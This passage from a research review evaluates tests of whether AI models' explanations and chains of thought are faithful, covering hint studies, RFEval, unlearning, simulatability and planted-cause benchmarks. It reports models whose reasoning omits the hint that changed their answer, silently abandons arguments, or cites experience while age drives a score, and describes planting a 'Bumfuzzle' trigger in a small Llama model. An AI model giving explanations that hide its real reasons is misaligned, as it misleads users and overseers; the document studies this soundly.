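With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and dataset, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the metadata, and smaller with the black squares. The indirect effects are good evidence that such chains aren't merely justifications added after the model has settled on an answer. However, the case in the last row of the table above would also produce an indirect effect. Age would influence the score through a text about inexperience, and the reader would be given the wrong reason for the score.

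### Inserted flaws

Newer tests are designed to make an unchanged answer more informative. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and legal decisions. They put the flawed text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count only cases in which the flawed text argues for a different position from the model's original reasoning, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be uninformative.

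A model passes on a problem if its output meets three conditions. First, its original reasoning and answer must take the same position. Second, after the insertion, the whole text must take a single position, unless the model explicitly identifies what was wrong with the earlier part. Third, the insertion must change the position of either the new reasoning or the answer.

The 12 open-weight models failed in 49.7% of cases. Pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24% on code to 70% on legal decisions. Most failures involved inconsistency after the insertion. Typically, the model abandons the flawed argument without identifying the flaw, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. This is a defect in an explanation because the reader sees an argument for one position followed by a different answer.

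The benchmark unfairly penalizes some honest responses, though. A model that openly points out the flaw in the bad argument and returns to its original position fails the third condition as written, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed sides. It would have passed if it had followed the argument to a wrong answer. This condition caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, so it probably doesn't explain the main result, but it does make a high score a doubtful goal for developers.

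The same problem affects the paper's finding that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of passes in two model families, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour correct answers and the right format over coherent reasoning. Reinforcement learning may also make models better at recovering from mistakes, which lowers the score unless they announce the correction and still change position somewhere.

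Han and colleagues also use a language model as a judge, but only to determine which position a text supports and whether the text identifies the flaw. Its judgements of position closely matched those of human annotators, with an F1 of 0.952.

### Rubrics with only one correct result

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the written reasoning determines the answer. To score a CV, for example, a model might first fill in a rubric with 10 points for experience, 16 for qualifications and 15 for references, which add up to 41. If an evaluator changes the points for experience to 25, the correct total becomes 56, and a model that still answers 41 has ignored the edit.

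The researchers tested 12 models on four such tasks. These are the shares of cases in which the model's answer followed from the written structure, averaged over the models:

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers with a rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims with a list of questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements with a table query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
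| Predicting a program's output from its steps | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the last and conclude that models don't reliably base their answers on the structure. But the last column requires success twice, so it can never exceed the first, and even random arithmetic slips would make it lower. On the chemistry answers, models followed the edited rubric almost as often as their own, so most of the 17-point drop comes from this requirement.

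The evidence is stronger for the programs. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, followed its own steps in 74% of cases and the edited steps in only 17%, the lowest rate of any model. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the result directly from the program, which remains in the prompt. Having more than one route to the answer measurably affects how often a model follows the edits.

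In another experiment, models had to pass the structure to an external tool that calculated the result, and the gap shrank to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. This setup is useful for anyone who wants an editable rubric to control the outcome. We learn less from it about how the models reached their answers without the tool, because the tool makes the answer depend on the structure by design.

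Training Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed edited structures increased how often its answers to the claim-checking task agreed with its own unedited lists, from 72% to 93% of cases. But the share that agreed both before and after an edit fell from 31% to 29%. Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer can therefore improve a lot without the answer depending more on the reasoning.

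### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Some tests compare the causes of the answer with the causes of the explanation. In CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, an evaluator calculates Shapley values for the input words twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. The score is high if the same words matter for both. As *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* describes it, the comparison uses cosine similarity,

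similarity(a, e) = a · e / (|a| |e|),

where a lists the importance of each input word for the answer and e lists its importance for the explanation. Suppose age and experience have importances of 0.8 and 0.2 for the CV score, but 0.1 and 0.9 for the explanation. The similarity is then 0.35, well below the maximum of 1.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* extends this idea from input words to internal states, using activation patching. In one of its examples, a model reads that two girls are decorating a tree in a room with blue curtains and has to say whether the curtains are red. The test has three runs:

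1. The model reads the original text.
2. It reads a version in which "red" replaces "blue", which should reverse the answer.
3. It reads the changed version again, but the researchers replace one internal state with the corresponding state from the first run.

If the third run makes the original answer more probable than the second did, the copied state carries information that matters for that answer. The researchers repeat this for each word and layer to map the effects on the answer. They then make a second map for the explanation and measure the cosine similarity between the two maps.

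They tested three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a pretrained and a chat version. The chat version scored higher in all nine comparisons across three datasets. However, the pretrained models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models saw none, so the difference may not come entirely from training. On common-sense questions, the measures also disagreed sharply (all values multiplied by 100):

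| Model | Word insertion | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B pretrained | 20 | 35 | 18 |
| 9B chat | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 27B pretrained | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| 27B chat | 59 | 15 | 37 |

The two chat models are nearly tied on word insertion and patching but far apart on CC-SHAP. The paper argues that CC-SHAP is less reliable because Shapley values require many unnatural combinations of words. In a check with one small model, patching gave the changed words more importance than the other words in nearly 95% of cases, while Shapley values often did not. This check favours patching because patching starts by changing exactly those words and then measures what restores the original output.

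The positive correlation between patching scores and plausibility, mentioned earlier, comes from only these six models, with 100 examples per task.

Neither CC-SHAP nor the patching score accounts for the meaning of the explanation. Suppose the model explains the score of 41 with "The applicant's age played no part." If the age on the CV strongly influenced both the score and this sentence, the two measures could be high even though the explanation is false.

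### Unlearning steps and removing concepts

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) try to remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model, because deleting the step from the chain of thought leaves that knowledge in place. They adjust the model's parameters until the step becomes less probable, while trying to preserve the model's other behaviour. The altered model then answers the question without a chain of thought. If unlearning at least one step changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

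Across four models and four datasets, 22% to 71% of chains passed. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the share was higher than in the added-mistake test. Some of these passes may be accidental, because unlearning a step also changed about 3% of the answers to other questions from the same dataset. A chain with five steps would therefore pass by accident about 13% of the time. Most of the results are well above that, so accidental damage is unlikely to explain them all.

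Tutek and colleagues consider the share of explanations that pass a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer could mean that the explanation was unfaithful, that unlearning missed the relevant knowledge, or that the model had another valid line of reasoning. Passing supports only a modest claim, since one relevant step is enough. Zaman and Srivastava applied the test to chains that did not mention a hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could evaluate passed in every setting. Those chains contained knowledge that mattered to the answer but omitted the hint that had changed it.

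The method can test whether a model relies on a general belief, such as that bookkeepers need ten years of experience. It is less suitable for testing reliance on the statement that this applicant has six years, because the model can read that in the CV.

Tutek and colleagues also had people rate how well individual steps supported the answer in the context of the chain. These ratings correlated only weakly with the effect of unlearning the step (0.15), though the correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers excluded steps whose removal made the original answer more probable. The raters may have judged the argument correctly and still been unable to tell which knowledge the model needed.

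Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, remove concepts from a model's internal state instead of changing its parameters. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the state as a small number of active features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The model answers a question once directly and once after a chain of thought. They find the features that are active both times, subtract them from the state in the direct run, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

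Removing the shared features had a large effect in the five models, while removing the same number of random other features had almost none. The effect was usually largest in the middle to late layers. The similarity between the two sets of features only weakly predicted the size of the effect. An example with above-median similarity had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% for a random example. Tests that measure only overlap can therefore mislead about causes.

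Wang and colleagues interpret a large effect as evidence that the chain is faithful. But they compare internal states at the point where the model gives its answer, and don't test whether the text accurately describes the shared concepts. Their case studies include influential concepts that never appear in the chain. For example, a model could rely on the concept of age in both runs but write only about experience. The test would then detect an important shared concept, but the applicant couldn't learn from the explanation that age had mattered.

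### Predicting the model on related inputs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests become less informative as models improve. These tests score only cases in which a hint changes the answer, so they can't evaluate a model that ignores hints. The paper quotes Anthropic acknowledging in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

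This is a serious problem for tests that depend on one kind of weakness, but some models still show the signal. Young's study used 498 questions, five types of hint and 12 open-weight models, for 29,880 possible runs. Assuming all of them finished, the models switched to the hinted answer in about a third. The rate was much lower for some hints, such as 11% when the prompt claimed the model had given the answer before.

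*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead uses the prediction test mentioned earlier, in which other language models predict the explained model's answers with and without its explanations. Each predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and a related new question. The measure is the normalized simulatability gain,

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

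If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they misled the predictors.

The new questions come from real records that differ from the original in at most two features, such as a heart patient's age and type of chest pain. This avoids strange edits, and the model can't make the test uninformative by ignoring hints. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Among the datasets, it was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest for diabetes, at 43%.

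Some prediction errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual NSG for both models was about 35%, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

A plausible explanation might also help prediction without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced explanations with ones by models from other families that had given the same original answer:

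| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than other models' explanations in every family, which the paper attributes to self-knowledge. But about nine tenths of the gain remained when another model had written the explanation. The models may use similar criteria, so that one model's explanation can be accurate for another, or any sensible explanation may help predictors guess what a sensible model would do. The advantage of 2 to 4 points for models' own explanations is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than the whole gain of about 30%.

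The results also depend on which related inputs are chosen. If most pairs of CVs differ in experience, an explanation of the effect of experience will predict most ratings correctly, even if it omits age. A bias that changes few decisions will have little effect on the average. When the researchers looked for features linked to misleading explanations in an income-prediction task, education and occupation stood out, while sex, race and age did not. That is reassuring about those records, but it doesn't rule out an undisclosed bias in the decisions about a particular applicant.

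In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

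## Testing the faithfulness tests on planted causes

Faithfulness tests often disagree, and with an ordinary model nobody can tell which test is right, because the true cause of the output is unknown. Researchers can instead build or alter a model so that they know the cause in advance. They then give a test two explanations, one that names the planted cause and one that doesn't, and see which scores higher.

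Suppose a company trains its CV model to subtract 20 points whenever the applicant was born before 1970. One explanation of the 58-year-old's score cites the birth year and another cites a lack of experience. A test fails if it rates the second explanation as more faithful, however sensible that explanation sounds. The company also has to check that the training worked, for example by editing the birth year on some CVs and confirming the 20-point difference.

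### Destroying what a model has learned

In an early, reverse form of this idea, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) removed what an image classifier had learned instead of adding a known cause. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't be showing anything the model learned. In a second check, they trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heat maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

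Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps even when the weights were random, and those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Whether Integrated Gradients passed depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, so someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately.

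The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A map of random dots, redrawn each time, would pass the check. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that such noise scores close to the best possible on a similarity measure commonly used for the check. Ranking methods by this check therefore favors noisy ones.

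Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when someone randomises a network's upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can respond to it either, so the lake should appear unimportant in the maps from before and after the change. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer, which leaves much of the output unchanged.

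In their own experiments, Guided Backprop did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation check but better at predicting the effect of blurring parts of the image. This may be because edges matter to most image classifiers. If so, a method can find important pixels by highlighting edges, without revealing much about a particular model. The randomisation check is good for rejecting methods whose maps stay much the same after complete randomisation, but not for ranking the methods that pass.

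### Models with a known mechanism

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) plant causes directly. They borrow from unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small piece of behaviour. Most of their models are small networks whose weights they set by hand to give each network one known behaviour, such as adding up its inputs or letting one feature cancel another. Their example of cancellation is a medical model that predicts a lower risk for a patient with a normal temperature, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.

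This approach can reveal errors in explanation software. One of the networks has features that can't affect its answer, but a popular library's version of DeepLIFT gave them large importance scores. Lee and colleagues traced this to an error in the library's normalisation step, and the method scored perfectly once they corrected it.

But even when people agree on how a hand-built network works, they can disagree about the correct explanation of its output. Suppose a normal temperature adds 5 points to the output and the drug cancels all of them, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues define the correct scores by removing the drug first, which raises the output to 5, and then the temperature, which lowers it back to 0. The drug therefore gets −5 and the temperature gets 5. Removing the temperature first would give both a score of 0. Shapley values average the two orders, giving −2.5 and 2.5,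 which their benchmark counts as an error.

Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to test planted shortcuts. The images show shapes on textured backgrounds, and in one version certain shapes appear more often on certain backgrounds, so a classifier can use the background to guess the shape. For a convolutional network, the methods placed about 95% of the importance on the shape when the backgrounds were balanced and about 50% when the shortcut was available, so they evidently picked up the change.

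For a vision transformer, another type of network, only about 70% of the importance fell on the shape even without the shortcut. Lee and colleagues suggest that this network relies more on scattered parts of the image. But the explanation methods could also be at fault, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because nobody set the network's weights by hand.

### Diagnosticity

These experiments mainly judge explanation methods. To judge the faithfulness tests themselves, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a test scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. For a test F and a pair in which explanation u is more faithful than explanation v, it is

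D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v).

Estimating this requires knowing which explanation in each pair is more faithful. Chan and colleagues relied on an assumption rather than planted causes. They assumed that importance scores from a real method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, are more faithful than random numbers. They prove that if this is true of each pair with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimate is off by less than ε, but they don't measure ε.

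Across 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, comprehensiveness rated the real method's scores above random ones about 76% of the time, and sufficiency did so about 74% of the time. This is a weak test, because an explanation can be better than random numbers and still miss the main cause. The comparison also favours removal tests somewhat, because one of the methods scores each word by deleting it and measuring the change in the output, which is nearly what comprehensiveness does.

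A stricter test, which checks only whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class, scored 8% for one model and 10% for the other. These scores are far below chance because Chan and colleagues count ties as failures, and most of the failures are ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, so the better and the worse explanation usually both fail the test.

### Two models that answer "No" for different reasons

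Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extend diagnosticity to written explanations. Random text would be too easy to reject, so they create two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons. In one example, they edit one version to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, so both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. The reverse holds for "Rihanna is a lawyer". Both explanations are fluent and support the same answer, so style alone can't distinguish the faithful one.

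There are four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy:** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" Tonga or France. A model can choose France because both cities are capitals or just because each is a city in its country. An edit changes the capitals, which should leave only the second reason.
- **Object counting:** the model counts how many items in a list belong to a category, and the edits change which items belong.
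- **Multi-hop reasoning:** the answer requires several facts. For example, more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The edits give Genghis Khan seven or eleven children, and the answer is "yes" either way because Caesar had three.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edit a model by putting the new fact in its prompt. They mostly write the explanations themselves, or generate them with another model, to ensure the explanations mention the edited facts.

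They compared seven tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, replacing it with filler, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. CC-SHAP compares what drives the answer with what drives the explanation, and they applied it both to chains of thought and to explanations given after the answer. The other two are simulatability and the insertion of words into the input. An earlier version of the paper reports these diagnosticity scores (Qwen first, then Gemma):

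| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
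| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no test beats the 0.50 baseline across all tasks and models. Paraphrasing did score above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but the difference was significant in only five. On multi-hop reasoning, no test was significantly better than 0.50.

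### Ties, signs and doubtful edits

This version of the paper counts ties as failures, so the bottom two rows don't mean that these tests nearly always prefer the wrong explanation. Simulatability can only be −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Both explanations of the "No" about Rihanna imply the same answer, so they usually help equally and get the same score. For a test that often produces ties, the chance level is therefore below 0.50.

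If a test prefers the faithful explanation in a share w of pairs, counting each tie as half a success would give it a score between w and (1 + w)/2. Simulatability's best result, 0.077, could therefore rise to at most 0.54. The test is nearly useless for telling these pairs apart, though it doesn't tend to prefer the unfaithful explanation.

The same correction weakens the finding that graded scores work better than yes-or-no scores. For Qwen on fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.824 when it measured the change in probability. Ties can't explain all of that gap, since correcting for them would raise the 0.008 to at most 0.504. On multi-hop reasoning, the two scores were 0.050 and 0.515, and ties could explain the whole difference.

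The published version of the paper counts a tie as half a success, drops the word-insertion test, and changes how the tests that alter the chain of thought treat a rise in confidence. The earlier version ignored whether confidence rose or fell and treated the explanation with the larger change as more faithful. Suppose the answer "No" has a probability of 0.95 with a faithful explanation, 0.70 with an unfaithful one that contradicts the fact in the prompt, and 0.90 when filler replaces either. Replacing the faithful explanation lowers the probability by 0.05 and replacing the unfaithful one raises it by 0.20, so the earlier version would rate the unfaithful explanation as more faithful.

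Something similar may have happened on a large scale. In the earlier version, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.084 on object counting with filler and 0.936 with paraphrasing. The filler test gives higher scores for larger changes and the paraphrasing test for smaller ones, so the same behaviour could have produced both results. With the new scoring, Zaman and Srivastava find that the filler test performs best overall, although results still vary by task and model.

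The other problem is that the edits may not have worked. Zaman and Srivastava check this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. An edited model should assign lower perplexity to its own explanation than to the other model's. This held for nearly all pairs on fact-checking but for fewer than half on the analogy task. Perplexity is only a rough check, because a model may assign low perplexity to a sentence as familiar as "The capital of France is Paris" even while following an instruction that the capital has changed. But without better evidence that the edits worked, there is no way to tell which explanation in these pairs is faithful.

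All the explanations in the analogies task follow one of two templates, one about capitals and one about cities. This undermines the most striking result in the table, the CC-SHAP scores of 0.318 and 0.939 on that task. A test that happens to favour one template will score near 0 or near 1 whether or not it detects faithfulness. The two scores do show that CC-SHAP's preference can reverse between models, but 0.939 is not good evidence that it works well on Gemma.

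Several findings hold up despite the ties. Without the analogy task, paraphrasing still has four significant results, on fact-checking and object counting. Ties counted against paraphrasing, so they can't have inflated these results. But the scores are between 0.561 and 0.609, which means paraphrasing picks the right explanation only about six times in ten. The difference between the models on fact-checking is also too large for ties to explain. Correcting for ties could raise Gemma's score with filler from 0.280 to at most 0.64, well below Qwen's 0.824. The difference may come more from training than from the model family, since the main experiments used the base version of Qwen and a chat version of Gemma, and the chat version of Qwen 7B scored 0.299.

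The evidence is weaker for the claim that results don't depend much on the editing method. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. They report correlations of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.96 between the two sets of scores. But these correlations depend heavily on the simulatability and word insertion tests, which score near zero under both methods. Without those tests, the correlations are −0.37 for fact-checking, 0.89 for analogies and 0.15 for object counting. The filler test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT.

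### From planted causes to learned ones

A planted cause is usually simpler and stronger than one a model acquires in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues' experiments with a language model show how much this can matter. They trained a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They also trained a second version more aggressively. Both responded to the word every time, but the explanation methods gave very different results (1 means that all the positive importance fell on the planted word):

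| Method | First version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The first version still solved about half of a set of school maths problems, while the second solved only 8%. The methods easily found the planted word only in the model that had lost much of its other ability. The low scores for the first version aren't necessarily errors. If deleting other words also changed the probability of the Chinese character, the planted word wasn't the only cause.

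A method that fails on planted causes doesn't always fail on trained networks. In the hand-built networks with cancelling features, Shapley sampling had an average error of 0.055, much lower than the 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. In networks trained on the same task, the errors were 0.068 for Shapley sampling and 0.060 for Integrated Gradients. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so gradients are less likely to vanish. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance.

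A test of written explanations could detect contradictions without being able to detect omissions. In Zaman and Srivastava's pairs, the unfaithful explanation usually contradicts a fact that the researchers have given the model. The explanation that the 58-year-old "lacks experience" doesn't contradict anything in the CV, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out age. Good results on the Rihanna questions are therefore weak evidence that a test would detect this omission.

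*Self-Interpretability* (2025) uses planted causes that are closer to the CV case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different attributes when choosing between options. They estimated the weights the models used, which correlated with the targets at 0.84 and 0.87. The models' reports of their weights correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the researchers had instilled the preferences, the models couldn't have produced these reports from general knowledge of what people usually value. Researchers could also run a faithfulness test on such models, using explanations that omit or misstate an attribute whose weight they have measured.

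Another option is to leave the model unedited and choose tasks whose output reveals some of the steps that produced it. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) used 13 such tasks to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models. Most faithfulness tests performed close to guessing and did worse on longer chains. The best AUROC was 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for individual steps, achieved by different tests. So the weak results on planted causes probably aren't just a product of editing the model, although tasks that reveal intermediate steps are also a special selection.

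To learn whether a test can detect age bias in a model that scores CVs, an evaluator could plant age penalties of 2, 5, 10 and 20 points in copies of the model and confirm each penalty by editing birth dates. The evaluator could then find the smallest penalty at which the test still prefers the explanation that names age. The result would apply to the original model only if that model uses age in much the same way as the copies do.

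## Which criterion captures the cause of an output

Researchers can disagree about the right explanation of an output even when they know exactly how the model works. Lee and colleagues set the weights of their medical network by hand, and it still wasn't obvious how much importance a normal temperature should get when a drug cancels its effect. An evaluator therefore needs a criterion, a precise rule for when an explanation counts as faithful. The main candidates are:

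| An explanation is faithful if | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the right size for each factor's effect | Anyone who can run the model can measure effects | The size depends on which change the evaluator makes |
| The output depends on the named factors, or they are enough to produce it | It matches what people ordinarily mean by "because" | Dependence and sufficiency can conflict |
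| It agrees with the model's internal computation | It can distinguish models that give identical outputs | The computation doesn't come labelled with reasons |
| It helps someone predict outputs for new inputs | It works for any form of explanation, including free text | Something correlated with the cause can predict just as well |
| The causal story people take from it is true | It rules out explanations that are accurate but misread | Readers may take different stories from the same explanation |

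### Effects, dependence and sufficiency

Explaining an output usually requires identifying which factors mattered most, and effect sizes let us compare factors in a common unit. For the 58-year-old's CV, changing only the age to 34 adds 22 points, while three more years of experience add 6. But five more years would raise the score to 51, enough for "qualified", and eleven more would add 22 points, as much as the age change. So "age mattered more than experience" is a definite claim only if it includes the ages and the number of years being compared.

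Dependence and sufficiency don't need a common unit. The "weak" rating depended on both factors, since either a younger age or five more years of experience would have changed it. Neither factor was sufficient alone, since a 34-year-old with six years of experience scores 63 and a 58-year-old with eleven years scores 51. An applicant contesting the rating needs to know what it depended on. A company defending it by citing the six years of experience would have to show that six years lead to "weak" at any age, which is false here.

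### Internal computation and prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, so agreement with the internal computation is the most literal criterion. It is the only one of the five that can distinguish two models that give the same output for every input but compute it differently. To apply it, researchers have to decide which internal states correspond to which reasons. They still rely on measured effects, because experiments such as activation patching measure how those states affect the output.

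Judging explanations by prediction avoids the question of what a cause is. If an explanation helps people or other models predict what the model will do with new inputs, it contains some information about the model. But an explanation that names a correlate instead of the cause, such as graduation year instead of birth date, can predict well if the two remain correlated in the new inputs.

### The causal story people take from an explanation

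Jacovi and Goldberg returned to the subject in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, which calls the usual demand for faithfulness "vague and incomplete". The paper examines models in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor gives the answer from those words alone. Researchers had called the highlights faithful because the predictor had no other input.

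Jacovi and Goldberg show that such highlights can still mislead. The selector might compute the answer itself and encode it in the position of the highlights, for example at the start of the text for one answer and at the end for another. To test this, they trained a separate classifier to predict the models' answers from the highlighted positions alone. It was right 52% to 63% of the time on a sentiment task with two answers and 35% to 42% of the time on news articles with four. The positions therefore carried some information about the answers, but this doesn't prove that the predictors used it, since words that support different answers may tend to appear in different places.

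The highlighted words can also hide the selector's reason behind a more acceptable one. In an invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then highlights "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. The predictor did use only "disappointed", but a reader would wrongly conclude that this word was the reason for the answer.

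Jacovi and Goldberg propose requiring that the causal story people take from an explanation be true of the model. Readers may interpret highlighted words as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence for a decision the model has already made. Models with a selector and a predictor can't guarantee that either interpretation is true. In their alternative, the model first decides from the whole text. A selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone.

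They also use this approach to contrast two answers. A model misclassified an article about a flaw in Siemens phones as technology news instead of business news. Without the headline, the model would have answered "business". Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error, so a developer can start by investigating those words.

The check solves less than the paper suggests. A model that reads the whole film review could call it negative because of "Iran", yet the highlight "disappointed" would still pass the check if that word alone also produced a negative answer. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not contain everything the model considered, but a reader who doesn't know this could make the same mistake as before. The paper lists eight possible interpretations of a highlight but reports no experiment on which ones readers assume.

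Under this proposal, people's expectations determine what an explanation claims, but the claim's truth still depends on facts about the model, so plausibility does not return as a criterion. If the 58-year-old understands "lacks experience" to mean that a few more years would change the rating, the recruiter can test whether they would.

### Three choices behind each criterion

Shanklin and colleagues also think that the demand for faithfulness is incomplete unless a criterion specifies which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight criteria in this way, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original criterion does. PGU, the counterpart of PGI, adds noise to all the features except the most important ones.

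| Criterion | Inputs compared with the original | Favourable result | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution scores predict the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with higher attribution scores cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
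| AOPC | More and more top features replaced | The score falls | Average |
| PGI | Noise added to the top features | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion curve | Top features restored to a blurred image | The score is high | Average |
| PGU | Noise added to the other features | The score barely moves | Average |

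Comprehensiveness and AOPC are both higher when the score falls further, and they differ only in the inputs they compare. PGI is higher when the score changes more in either direction. If altering a named feature makes a "weak" rating more probable, this counts in favour of the explanation under PGI but against it under the other two criteria.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement is unavoidable because an explanation doesn't by itself determine what it means. A highlighted phrase may mean that the output depends on the phrase or that the phrase is enough to produce it. A list of attribution scores may be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features or just a selection of the top few. Nobody can judge whether an explanation is accurate without first deciding what it means. Shanklin and colleagues think this has to be decided from how the explanation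 is used, and they consider its form, the rules that govern it and its purposes.

### What US law requires of a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to people they turn down, which fall under Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

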